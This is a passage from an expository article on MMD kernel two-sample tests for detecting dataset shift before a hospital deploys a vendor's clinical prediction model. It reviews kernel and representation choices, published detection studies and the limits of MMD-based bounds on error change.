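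One solution is to choose the kernel that gives the greatest power. When the distributions differ, the estimate varies around the true MMD² with a standard deviation of roughly s/√n, where s depends on the kernel. With large samples, power depends mainly on the ratio MMD²/s, so researchers look for the kernel that maximises this ratio. Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2017) did this in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, applied the same idea to kernels that compare data points after a neural network has transformed them.

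Such methods usually learn the kernel on one part of the data and run the test on the rest, because using the same data for both would pick up differences that exist only by chance. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya point out that this split can reduce power when samples are small. A hospital with 100 patients would have perhaps 50 left for the test. A kernel optimised for power, like a classifier that predicts the site, may also pick up differences unrelated to the outcome.

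Another solution is to use several bandwidths at once. Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, run a test at each bandwidth and reject if any of them passes an adjusted threshold, which avoids splitting the data. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya instead combine the estimates into one statistic that accounts for their variability and correlation. In their simulations this was more powerful than single-kernel tests across a range of differences, because small bandwidths detect local differences and large ones global differences. But adding kernels does not always help. Chatterjee and Ramdas tried several combinations with their own test and found that Gaussian kernels at three bandwidths improved power, but one Gaussian and one Laplace kernel, both at the median bandwidth, did not.

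Combining a few bandwidths is probably the safest choice for the hospital with the vendor's offer, because the hospital rarely knows in advance at what scale its patients differ from the source's, and it has too few patients to set half aside for learning a kernel.

### Many inputs

Power also tends to fall as the number of inputs grows. In the creatinine example from the previous section, going from 2 standardised inputs to 50 reduced MMD² by a factor of 18, but reduced its chance variation by a factor of only about four. With 50 patients per site, the true MMD² is about 11 standard deviations above zero when there are 2 inputs and about 2.5 when there are 50. The test will almost always detect the difference with 2 inputs, but will sometimes miss it with 50 because 2.5 standard deviations is close to the threshold.

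*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance Based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High Dimensions* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) reports that the power of these tests fell as inputs were added while the overall difference between the distributions was held fixed. Some researchers had believed that the tests work well with many inputs, partly because the rate at which the estimate converges does not depend on the number of inputs. They had also relied on examples in which each added input brought a further difference between the distributions, which made the problem easier.

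Removing inputs that the model doesn't use therefore makes the test more powerful and prevents a rejection based on a variable that cannot affect the predictions.

### Computing cost

The standard estimate compares every patient with every other, so doubling the number of patients quadruples the work. With 10,000 patients at each site, there are about 200 million pairs. Each reshuffle can reuse the same similarities but requires summing them again.

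Zaremba and colleagues divide the data into blocks, calculate MMD² within each block and average the results. When the sites are the same, the average is approximately normal, so the test doesn't require reshuffling. On 2,000 samples, their fastest version took about a thousandth of a second, compared with 129 seconds for the standard estimate with resampling. But that version ignores most of the pairs, and for the grid of clusters at bandwidth 1, it needed 26,400 samples to match the standard test with 190. A version with larger blocks needed 886.

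More recent methods lose less power. Chatalic and colleagues use the *Nyström approximation*, which selects a subset of patients from the pooled sample as landmarks and describes every patient by their similarity to the landmarks. MMD is then approximately the distance between the two sites' average descriptions, and each reshuffle only requires recomputing the averages. With 20,000 patients and 141 landmarks (the square root of 20,000), the method computes under 3 million similarities instead of 200 million. In experiments on synthetic data and simulated particle collisions, the approximate test matched the power of the exact test wherever the researchers could run both. On the synthetic data, its false alarm rate was 4.4% at a nominal level of 5%.

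Chatterjee and Ramdas have another way to avoid reshuffling. They go through the data in pairs, one patient from each site, and use the earlier pairs to estimate the witness function. For each new pair, they subtract the function's value for the target patient from its value for the source patient. If the sites have the same distribution, this difference is zero on average whatever the earlier pairs were, so the running total is a *martingale*, a process whose expected next change is always zero. With suitable scaling, the total is approximately normal in large samples, so the 5% threshold is 1.645. The method still compares all the patients with each other, but it does this once instead of hundreds of times and loses only a little power.

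These savings matter for particle physics, where sample sizes reach the millions. A hospital with a few thousand stays can run the standard permutation test on an ordinary computer and has little reason to give up statistical power for speed.

### Farm cameras and young canoeists

Two studies published in 2026 used MMD to help explain how a model performed on new data, and they got opposite results. In *Cross-Camera Cow Identification via Disentangled Representation Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out to recognise individual dairy cows from 7,378 images of the same 60 cows, taken at five camera positions on one farm in China. Before training any identification model, they used a permutation test to compare the raw pixels from each pair of positions. Every p-value was far below 0.05, and the researchers concluded that this revealed the "fundamental reason" models trained in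 one setting fail in another.

The rejections are believable because one camera position shows cows from the side and another from above, so the images obviously differ. The p-values are probably too small, though, because there are about 120 images of each cow and these are not independent, even after the researchers removed near-duplicate frames. The proposed explanation is also plausible. A cow's identity does not change with the camera, so the failure is likely to come from the change in images.

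However, the test does not establish that explanation. A standard network trained on four positions and tested on the fifth identified 70.3% of images correctly at the easiest position and only 9.9% at the hardest, where the camera looks down on the cows' backs. The test rejected for every pair, so a rejection does not indicate how accurate the network will be at a new position. Wang and colleagues then trained a different model that also used unlabelled images from the new position, and accuracy at the hardest position rose to 72.6%. The raw images and the MMD between them were unchanged, so how much a difference in inputs matters depends on the model.

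Saal, Teunissen and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropometrics, physical fitness, and sport-specific performance of young German canoe sprint athletes*, trained a model to predict which young canoeists would later compete internationally. They tested transfer over time rather than between places. The source data came from 729 athletes tested between 1992 and 2019, and the targets were cohorts of 21, 44 and 38 athletes tested in the same German state in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The model's AUC was 0.81 in cross-validation on the source data and between 0.68 and 0.73 in the new cohorts. MMD for the three cohorts was 0.266, 0.239 and 0.473, and the researchers report that the multivariate shift was not statistically significant.

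That result is weak evidence that the athletes were similar. By the formula above, comparing 21 athletes with 729 is about as informative as comparing two groups of 41. The researchers also tested the 11 numerical variables one at a time in each cohort, and 9 of the 33 comparisons were significant after a Bonferroni correction. The largest shift was in age, at about one standard deviation.

Small samples may not be the only reason the multivariate test failed to reject. The squared MMD for 2023 is 0.224. If the two groups had the same distribution, the biased estimate would average at most 1/38 + 1/729, or 0.028, so the observed value is at least eight times that average. Saal and colleagues do not give a p-value or say how they set the threshold. If they used a bound that holds for every distribution, such as one that Gretton and colleagues derived in 2012, MMD would have had to exceed about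 0.85 in that cohort, and it was only 0.47. A permutation test on the same data might well have rejected.

The canoe study therefore does not show that the inputs stayed the same and that something else must have caused the loss. The share of athletes who reached international level also rose, from 8% in the source data to between 20% and 24% in the new cohorts, and a test on inputs does not measure that change. The size of MMD did not match the size of the loss either. The 2023 cohort was the furthest from the source data and had the highest AUC of the three, but with only five to nine international athletes in each cohort, that order could easily be due to chance.

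## Should the test compare raw inputs, learned features or model outputs?

The cow study compared raw pixels, which few researchers do. A greyscale X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs, and most of them change if the patient stands a centimetre further to the left, even though the chest is the same. The test's power also tends to fall as the number of inputs grows. Researchers therefore usually convert each image, and often each hospital record, into a shorter list of numbers called its *representation*, and calculate MMD from those lists.

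Here φ(x) is the representation of patient x. If P = Q, then φ(X) and φ(Z) also have the same distribution, so a permutation test on representations keeps its false alarm rate, as long as researchers did not choose φ by looking for differences between the samples being tested. The converse fails because a representation can give many different patients the same values. Two hospitals can therefore have different distributions of X but the same distribution of φ(X), and no kernel applied to the representations can detect that difference.

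### What each representation discards

Comparing raw inputs discards no information. A hospital with a few dozen inputs per record can standardise and compare them directly, then trace a difference to a particular laboratory test or age group. However, irrelevant inputs make differences in the relevant ones harder to detect.

*Principal components* are the weighted sums of the inputs that vary most across patients. The first 32 or 64 often retain most of the variation in an image, but they lose whatever varies little at the source, even if it matters. Suppose a new scanner adds a bright line along the edge of every X-ray. If those pixels are always black at the source, components calculated from source images give them no weight, so the line doesn't affect the comparison.

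A network pretrained on a large collection of other images turns each image into hundreds or thousands of *features*. Many such networks are self-supervised, meaning they learn without labels such as diagnoses, so their features tend to reflect the scanner and the patient's build as well as disease. One common method trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. This makes the features insensitive to the alterations used in training. If those included changes in brightness, the features might not differ between two hospitals whose images differ only in brightness.

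The test can use the deployed model's own features, taken from its *penultimate layer*, the last layer before its outputs. Training shapes these features for the model's task, so a change in them is more likely to affect predictions, but the test can miss a new group of patients. Suppose a pneumonia model was trained only on adults and the target hospital also treats children. If the features capture little besides how white the lungs look, children may have the same features as adults, and the test will not reveal a group for whom the model could be wrong. If the developers trained the network to make features from different sites match, MMD on those features will be small by design.

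The model's *outputs* are its predicted probabilities, often a single number per patient. Comparing them is well suited to label shift. Lipton and colleagues showed that, under label shift, this comparison is enough to detect any change in how often each outcome occurs if the model separates the outcomes well enough. But it misses any change that leaves the overall distribution of predictions the same, even if the model now overestimates some patients' risks and underestimates others'.

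A shift in a model's features can partly or wholly disappear in its outputs. In most networks, the step from features to outputs is linear: z = Wh + b, where h is the list of features, W a matrix of weights, b a constant and z the outputs before their conversion to probabilities. If a new scanner adds the same δ to every patient's features and Wδ = 0, no output changes. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, studied two chest X-ray models with 1,024 features and five outputs of interest, so the features can move in 1,019 independent directions without affecting those outputs. On average, a shift in a random direction would have only 0.5% of its squared length in the directions that do affect them.

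The researchers then moved the features of 2,000 X-rays in a direction that the models ignore, by three different amounts in each model. A test on 64 principal components of the features rejected all six times, and a test on the outputs never did. The rejections were close to guaranteed, because the researchers had derived δ from the direction in which the features vary most. Still, the experiment shows that a test on a model's own features can raise an alarm over a change that has no effect on its predictions.

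### Detection rates on simple images

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the usual starting point for comparing representations. The researchers used two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs of ten kinds of object. They altered the target images in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating images, removing images from one class, and making tiny "adversarial" changes designed to fool the model. They applied each alteration to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images and repeated every experiment on five random splits of the data.

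They ran MMD, with the median heuristic, on each multidimensional representation. As an alternative, they compared each dimension separately with a *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and applied a Bonferroni correction. They also trained a classifier to tell source from target. The table gives the share of shifts each method detected at the 5% level.

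| Representation and test | 50 target images | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, MMD | 22% | 32% | 55% |
| 32 principal components, MMD | 33% | 40% | 55% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 40% | 45% | 61% |
| Model outputs, MMD | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 26% | 41% | 54% |
| Model outputs, separate tests | 47% | 51% | 70% |
| Source–target classifier | 11% | 28% | 51% |

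An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An untrained autoencoder, with random weights, was still the best representation for MMD. Model outputs were the best representation overall when used with separate tests, but the worst for MMD with 1,000 images.

The median heuristic probably explains part of that contrast. A confident model with ten classes gives each image a probability near 1 for one class and near 0 for the others. About nine in ten pairs of images belong to different classes and have outputs about 1.4 apart, so the median distance is about 1.4. If the model's top probability drops from 0.99 to 0.95, the outputs move by only about 0.05, and MMD at that bandwidth barely changes. The grid of clusters in the previous section had the same problem. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test depends only on how the values rank, so it can detect small changes in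 confidence.

Detection rates also varied widely around the averages, depending on the type of shift. With 1,000 images, the tests on outputs detected 83% of adversarial shifts, compared with 40% for MMD on the autoencoder's features. For heavy noise, MMD did better, detecting 100% compared with 87% for the tests on outputs. Both methods nearly always missed faint noise.

A detected shift was not always harmful. In one experiment, the source photographs showed 100 objects from one range of angles and the target photographs showed the same objects from the opposite side. The tests detected a clear difference, but the model's accuracy did not fall. To check for harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having someone label the target images that a source–target classifier ranks as most distinctive, then measuring the model's accuracy on those images.

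### Scanners, patients and disease frequency

Artificial noise on small pictures is very different from a change of hospital. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) resampled real chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina to change the frequency of disease, the share of women or the mix of scanners. They compared separate tests on the outputs with MMD on features from several networks.

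Tests on outputs were much better at detecting changes in the frequency of disease, while tests on most features were better at detecting changes in the images. With 250 mammography exams, the tests on outputs detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while MMD on features detected at least 80% with every network except one with random weights. On chest X-rays, the tests on outputs detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women. The poor result for random weights suggests that the untrained autoencoder that succeeded in *Failing Loudly* would not do as well on subtler medical shifts.

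Roschewitz and colleagues argue against using the deployed model's own features, because training skews those features towards the model's task. They recommend using features from self-supervised networks instead. Their mammography result is a partial exception, since the model's own features also exceeded 80%.

Outputs did better in a study of 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) applied MMD to features from a trained autoencoder, to a model's outputs, and to both together. The combination was usually the most sensitive, but outputs alone were nearly as good. The model estimated the probability of 14 conditions, and those 14 outputs retain more information about the image than the single pneumonia output of the chest X-ray model used by Roschewitz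 and colleagues. The samples were also larger, at 4,000 images each.

Even with 4,000 images, the combined test detected some changes only when they were large. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase in those over 65. For an increase in the share of men, the p-value fell below 0.05 only at 40%, and with 500 images it never fell below 0.1. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. When COVID-19 arrived, the combined test detected the change after a delay, while the model's average AUC stayed about the same. Kore and colleagues take this as a reason to monitor inputs as well as performance. For a hospital that wants to predict performance, it is another case where the test detected a change but the model did not clearly get worse.

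A representation that detects more shifts may be less useful for predicting harm. Badea and colleagues applied 30 image changes, such as blur, rotation and lower resolution, to X-rays. Tests on principal components of the features detected a shift in 97% of cases, and tests on outputs did so in 52%. They then tried to predict how much each change would worsen the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The shift in the average predicted probability was the best predictor, and neither feature-based measure beat a baseline that always guessed the average harm.

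For losses in AUC, however, MMD on the features ranked best. This makes some sense, because a general rise in predicted probabilities directly affects the Brier score but may not change the AUC. The evidence is limited to artificial changes, and neither model reached the minimum average AUC of 0.75 that the researchers had set beforehand.

### Familiar patients in new proportions

Two hospitals can treat the same kinds of patients in different proportions. No individual image from the target hospital then looks unusual, so a check for outliers would find nothing. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* by restricting the target to one subgroup of a mixed source. They compared a classifier trained to tell source images from target images, MMD with a deep kernel, and separate tests on the deployed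 model's outputs. The first two learn their features from images at both sites, so those features are fitted to the difference being tested.

The first experiment used handwritten digits, half of which were partly covered. A model classified 98.6% of the intact digits correctly and 91.9% of the covered ones. When the target contained only covered digits, the classifier and the deep kernel detected the shift reliably with 100 images, but tests on the model's outputs still had low power with 500.

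The second dataset consisted of images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. A tumour-detection model was 86.0% accurate overall, but its accuracy ranged from 75.9% to 92.6% between hospitals. When the target contained images from only one hospital, the classifier detected the shift very reliably, and the deep kernel did well with about 50 images or more. Tests on outputs were weaker, and their power varied by hospital. However, the model had trained on images from all five hospitals, so this was an easier transfer than the one the vendor proposes.

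The third dataset had about 130,000 retinal images, which a model graded for eye damage from diabetes with an overall accuracy of 86.8%. The table gives the model's accuracy in each subgroup and the power of two of the tests.

| Target contains only | Model accuracy | Classifier, 100 images | Deep kernel, 100 images | Deep kernel, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-quality images | 84.5% | 100% | 22% | 94% |
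| Patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 84.3% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Women | 87.9% | 78% | 6% | 18% |
| One ethnic group | 81.0% to 90.0% | 99% | 80% | 90% |

Tests on outputs detected the fall in image quality only 24% of the time with 100 images. They did notably well for patients with other conditions, probably because those conditions affect the model's grades.

How often a shift was detected did not match how much it harmed the model's accuracy. The classifier detected the shift to women in 78% of tests, although the model was slightly more accurate for women than overall. It also detected nearly every shift to a single ethnic group, whether accuracy in that group was above or below average.

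The classifier's advantage required many training images. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) repeated the retinal experiments with training sets of different sizes. With 1,000 training images, the classifier detected the fall in quality in 81% of tests on 100 further images, but it detected the shift in sex in only 4% of tests on 500, no more than the false-alarm rate. It needed 30,000 training images to detect that shift 79% of the time. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model is unlikely to have so many. Tests on outputs need no training images from the target, and they needed only 100 images to detect every shift to patients with other conditions.

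### Mortality predictions at seven Toronto hospitals

The study closest to the vendor's offer is *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 143,049 patients on general medical wards at five academic and two community hospitals. The researchers trained a network on 91 inputs, mostly laboratory tests and administrative data, to predict death in hospital within two weeks. To choose a test, they added noise to the records or swapped inputs, then tried several combinations of representation and test. MMD on the model's outputs did best. This differs from the result in *Failing Loudly*, perhaps because a single risk of death varies smoothly between patients instead of forming ten tight clusters.

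The test found shifts for patients from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals, and for patients under 65, with larger differences at younger ages. It found none between men and women. It also found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. A comparison of the raw troponin values might well have found one, because the newer blood test measures levels too low for the older one to detect. The test did find a shift when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. It found no difference for the pandemic period as a whole, but a rolling 14-day window revealed one in April 2020.

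Moving a model from community to academic hospitals produced a shift, but moving one in the opposite direction did not. MMD is symmetric, so comparing the same patients in any fixed representation, such as raw inputs, would have given the same value in both directions. Here the test compared the outputs of the model being transferred, and the two models had learned from different patients.

Subasri and colleagues report that the shifts they identified reduced the AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), or both. In the move from community to academic hospitals, the AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, the AUC rose by 0.07 but the AUPRC fell by 0.26. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, so a lower death rate among younger patients could explain part of that fall. After the change in BNP testing, the AUC fell by 0.12 for respiratory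 diseases and by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system. These are some of the largest changes among many subgroups, so chance probably exaggerates them.

The study's results are encouraging for comparing model outputs. But it covers only about a dozen comparisons in one city, and a single alarm could reflect a loss in some patients and a gain in others.

### Pretrained networks can disagree

A hospital that prefers general features still has to choose a network, and the choice can decide the result. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) compares two collections of skin images using four pretrained networks. Each image from the second collection receives a p-value, which is small if the image looks untypical of the first. If the collections were alike, the median would be near 0.5. For the same images, the median ranged from 0.004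 with one network, which suggests the collections are very different, to 0.778 with another, which gives no sign that the second is untypical of the first. The other two networks gave medians of 0.082 and 0.388.

Developers design some networks to produce features that stay stable across scanners. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) compares two networks on MRI scans taken with different settings, which make the same tissue look lighter or darker. Features from one network, anatomix, were visibly more stable than those from the other. This helps a model that has to handle both settings, but a test on those features would be less likely to detect the change in settings. The choice of layer also matters, because the last layers may lose fine detail.

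Pretrained networks also exist for tabular data, such as hospital records. *TabMF* (2026) uses them to represent whole datasets and measures the distance between source and target, though not with MMD, on nine prediction tasks. The rank correlation between this distance and the published loss of accuracy was 0.93 and 0.92 for two versions of the method, and 0.85 for the best alternative. The researchers acknowledge that nine tasks are too few to say which representation is best.

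### Testing features and outputs together

Since features and outputs can be used to detect different shifts, several groups use both. CheXstray, a monitoring system described in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, combines image features, predicted probabilities and scanner metadata into one score. A single score is convenient, but it doesn't show which of the three has changed.

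Roschewitz and colleagues keep the results separate and use them to identify the kind of shift. They first test whether the model's outputs and the features of a self-supervised network differ between source and target, with a Bonferroni correction. If either differs, they estimate the frequency of disease at the target from the model's outputs, resample the source to match it, and test again. If the features no longer differ, they attribute the shift to disease frequency. If the features still differ, they conclude that the images themselves have changed, and that disease frequency has changed too if the outputs differed before the resampling but not after it.

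If a new scanner affects the outputs in the same way as a change in disease frequency would, this procedure will estimate the frequency incorrectly. It also has no category for conditional shift.

The hospital with the vendor's offer could run both kinds of test on its records. Testing the inputs means comparing the standardised variables that the model uses, which requires patient records from the source. Testing the outputs requires only the model's predictions for the hospital's own patients and a list of predictions for source patients, which the vendor may be more willing to share. If the inputs differ but the predictions do not, the model may be insensitive to the difference, or it may wrongly score unfamiliar patients as if they were like the source patients. Testing the predictions does not help to detect a change in P(Y | X) alone, because the model calculates them from the inputs.

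## What does the discrepancy imply about a model's error?

MMD can be used to calculate an upper limit on how much a model's average error can change between two sites, but the limit also depends on facts about the model that a hospital usually does not have. Neither an MMD nor a p-value measures how many patients the model will misclassify.

### A limit on the change in error

A loss is a penalty for each prediction. It could be 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, or the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which the Brier score averages. Let r(x) be the model's expected loss for patients with inputs x. The average loss at the source is E r(X). Under covariate shift, patients with the same inputs have the same expected loss at both sites, so the average loss at the target is E r(Z).

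MMD is the largest difference in averages that any function of length 1 or less can achieve. If r belongs to the kernel's function space and has length ‖r‖, known as its *norm*, then r/‖r‖ has length 1 and its averages differ by at most the MMD. Multiplying by ‖r‖ gives

|E r(Z) − E r(X)| ≤ ‖r‖ × MMD(P, Q)

*Scatter Component Analysis* (2015) derives a bound of this type for squared error and describes it as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to connect MMD with performance at the target.

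The exact change in loss is ‖r‖ × MMD × cos θ, where MMD is the length of the difference in mean embeddings, μ_Q − μ_P, and θ is the angle between r and that difference. The cosine can be anything from −1 to 1, depending on whether the model does badly on the patients who are more common at the target.

In a simple example, a model has one input, which follows N(0, 1) at the source and N(1, 1) at the target, and a kernel with bandwidth 1 gives an MMD of 0.42. The expected loss is r(x) = 0.5 exp(−x²/2), which is highest for patients at 0. This function is half of a kernel function centred at 0, so its norm is 0.5 and the average loss can change by at most 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21. The source average is 0.354, so the target average must lie between 0.143 and 0.564. It is actually 0.275, lower than at the source because the target has fewer patients near 0. This decrease is 37% of the maximum change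 the bound permits.

### The term for conditional shift

If P(Y | X) also differs, the same patient can have an expected loss r_P(x) at the source and r_Q(x) at the target. The change in average loss then has two parts:

E r_Q(Z) − E r_P(X) = [E r_P(Z) − E r_P(X)] + E[r_Q(Z) − r_P(Z)]

The bound applies to the first part. The second part is the change in expected loss for patients with the same inputs, averaged over the target's patients. For a classifier scored as right or wrong on a yes-or-no outcome, the size of this change for each patient is |Q(Y = 1 | x) − P(Y = 1 | x)|, the difference in that patient's risk between the sites. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) gives a bound with a similar separate term for the difference between the sites' labelling rules.

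Inputs without outcomes cannot limit this term to anything below 1, so a hospital that leaves it out has assumed covariate shift.

Most published bounds have a similar gap. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) lists 25 bounds, 22 of which contain a term that nobody can estimate without outcomes from the target. Often that term is the best possible classifier's combined error at both sites. None of the original papers calculated its full bound.

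### Why the bound rarely gives a usable number

A hospital can estimate the MMD, but it does not know ‖r‖. Even if it could observe r exactly for a finite number of patients, many functions would pass through the same values, some with much larger norms than others. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) gives an easily calculated formula for the smallest of these norms. However, the bound requires an upper limit on ‖r‖, and the smallest norm is only a lower limit.

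Researchers who design safe control systems also need to bound this norm and have the same difficulty doing so. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that there is no known practical example of deriving a concrete upper bound on the norm from realistic prior knowledge. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) proposes inferring the norm from how quickly the approximation error shrinks as data accumulate. That work concerns functions that can be sampled directly. A hospital has less information, because it never observes r(x), only whether the prediction for each patient was right.

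With a 0/1 loss, the norm may not be finite. Suppose r is 0 for one patient and 1 for another just across the model's decision threshold. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, any function that takes both values has a norm of at least 1.3 if the patients are 1 unit apart, 10 if they are 0.1 apart and 100 if they are 0.01 apart. A function that jumps therefore has no finite norm, and the bound does not apply to it.

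Such jumps are common in medicine. Suppose a model flags every patient whose risk of death exceeds 10%, and its estimates of risk are exactly right. Among patients just below the threshold, 10% die without being flagged, so the error is 10%. Among patients just above it, 90% are flagged but survive, so the error is 90%. At a threshold of 50% the jump disappears, but r still has a sharp corner there.

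The Gaussian kernel also excludes functions with corners. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) calls its space "small" because every function in it has derivatives of all orders. The space also excludes constant functions, according to *A Kernel-Based Approach for Modelling Gaussian Processes with Functional Information* (2022), but this is harmless here because a constant adds the same amount to the loss at both sites and cancels. A result in *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Minh, 2012) implies a more serious restriction, that a bell curve belongs to the space only if its standard deviation is more than about 0.71 bandwidths. Suppose the input is age, the bandwidth is 17 years, and a model's error follows a bell curve centred on age 80 with a standard deviation of 10 years. That curve is outside the space even though it is smooth.

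A hospital could use a smoother loss, such as the Brier score, or a rougher kernel. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (Karvonen and Oates, 2026) argues against using the Gaussian kernel by default in Gaussian process regression, which fits curves with a measure of uncertainty. It recommends Matérn kernels, whose spaces include less smooth functions. With a single input, the roughest commonly used Matérn kernel allows functions with corners, but no continuous kernel allows functions with jumps.

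Another option is to replace r with a smooth approximation and add the approximation error at each site to the bound. The closer the approximation is to a jump, the larger its norm, so reducing the approximation error increases the part of the bound that depends on the norm. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that the assumption about the loss cannot be tested unless the source includes every kind of patient at the target, although the assumption is more plausible if r is believed to be smooth.

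The bound also does not cover the AUC, the measure that medical studies report most often. The bound applies to an average of losses over individual patients, whereas the AUC depends on comparisons between pairs of patients.

### Bounds calculated on real images

Breitholtz and Johansson also tested how informative the bounds are in favourable conditions. They built two image tasks in which covariate shift held by design and every kind of target image also occurred at the source. In the medical task, the source combined one public collection of chest X-rays with 20% of a second, and the target was the rest of the second. Neural networks had to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding. The researchers calculated four bounds, one of which used MMD between raw pixels. The formula for that bound omits the norm, which amounts to assuming that the norm is at most 1.

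On both tasks, all four bounds initially exceeded 100% error, so they ruled out no possible error rate. Some became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to choose the starting point for the calculation. Much of the excess arose because it is hard to guarantee a network's error from the data used to train it. The hospital with the vendor's offer can largely avoid that problem, because the model is already trained and held-out source patients give a direct estimate of its error at the source.

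The MMD term is harder to avoid. In the experiments it was large and the same for every network, and it dominated the MMD bound early in training. The formula also includes an allowance for sampling error in the MMD. At 95% confidence, with a kernel whose maximum is 1, the allowance is 0.82 for 100 patients at each site and 0.26 for 1,000. With 100 patients at each site, the bound would therefore be almost useless even if the estimated MMD were zero.

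A more basic objection is that a hospital that knew r well enough to state its norm would not need the bound. It could average r over its own patients to obtain the expected loss directly, including whether it goes up or down. But r may be poorly known for the kinds of patients who are rare at the source. Karvonen and Oates show that the Gaussian kernel is unreliable in this situation. When they placed all the data in one corner of a square, regression with that kernel gave almost no uncertainty for a neighbouring region that contained no data.

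### From a bound to a diagnostic

*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound of this kind to diagnose what happens when a new model replaces an old one. In their example, developers update hospital A's imaging model with data from new scanners at hospital B. Hospital A wants to know whether the new model will do worse on its existing patients. In the vendor's offer, by contrast, a single model moves from one site to another.

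TRACE (Theoretical Risk Attribution under Covariate-shift Effects) adds up three kinds of term:

1. For each model, the difference between its loss on training data and on held-out data.
2. The average distance between the two models' outputs on images from hospital B, called the model change.
3. A penalty for the difference in inputs between the hospitals, multiplied by how sensitive the models' losses are to their inputs.

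The total, with allowances for sampling error, is meant as an upper limit on the change in loss at hospital A. The diagnostic also reports each term separately to suggest a cause. A large first term suggests overfitting, a large model change suggests unstable retraining, and a large penalty suggests that the inputs have shifted a lot.

By default the penalty uses a Wasserstein distance. The MMD version needs ‖r‖. To estimate it, Anjidani and colleagues use kernel ridge regression to fit a smooth function to the new model's observed losses on held-out images from hospital B, then calculate the function's norm. This requires outcomes from hospital B. The regression also penalises large norms, so the estimate may well be too small. Anjidani and colleagues describe it as a way to set the scale of the MMD term and not as a certified upper limit, so the total is not a guarantee.

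The totals were far above the actual changes. In one synthetic test with two clusters of points, the loss changed by 0.71, but the diagnostic came to 32.7, which was above the cap the researchers had set on the loss. Nearly all of that total came from model change. In another test, on two interlocking crescents, the MMD version gave 17.7 for an actual change of 0.33.

Anjidani and colleagues put more weight on whether the diagnostic ranks changes correctly. On the synthetic data, the rank correlation between a simplified MMD score and the actual change was 0.98 for the clusters and 0.76 for the crescents. High correlations are unsurprising here because the researchers made the shifts progressively more severe, which increased both the score and the actual change.

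A test on real images was less favourable to MMD. The researchers took a model trained on photographs and retrained it on paintings, adding 50 paintings in each of five rounds, chosen to minimise the MMD. From the first round to the last, the MMD fell from 0.177 to 0.098, but the change in error on photographs grew from 3.4 to 4.5 percentage points and the model change more than doubled. The paper reports that the diagnostic stayed between 5 and 9 times the actual change, but that range covers only the runs that minimised the Wasserstein distance. In the MMD runs, the ratio varied from 12 to 30. Neither range measures how tight the bound is, because the reported ratios match a rescaled score divided by a change in percentage points.

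The best result came from 20 versions of the photograph model, each retrained on sketches. A score that added the shift penalty to model change had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the change in loss on photographs, and one threshold separated every harmful update from every harmless one. However, the MMD and the Wasserstein distance were nearly constant across the 20 versions, so the score varied almost entirely because of model change. A hospital that installs a finished model without retraining it has no model change to measure, so it would have to rely on the shift penalty, which this experiment did not test.

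### Four moves with known answers

An invented example shows what MMD leaves out. Each patient has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, which are independent and follow N(0, 1) at the source. If X₁ is between −0.5 and 0.5, the outcome is equally likely to be positive or negative. Otherwise it has the same sign as X₁. The model predicts the sign of X₁ and ignores X₂. At the source, 38.3% of patients are in the random band and the model is wrong for half of them, so its error is 19.1%.

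| Move | MMD² (bandwidth 1) | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of X₂ rises by 1 | 0.102 | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Mean of X₁ rises by 1 | 0.102 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| Opposite move: mean of X₁ falls from 1 to 0 | 0.102 | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Same inputs, but outcomes become negative for X₁ between 0.5 and 1 | 0 | 19.1% | 34.1% |

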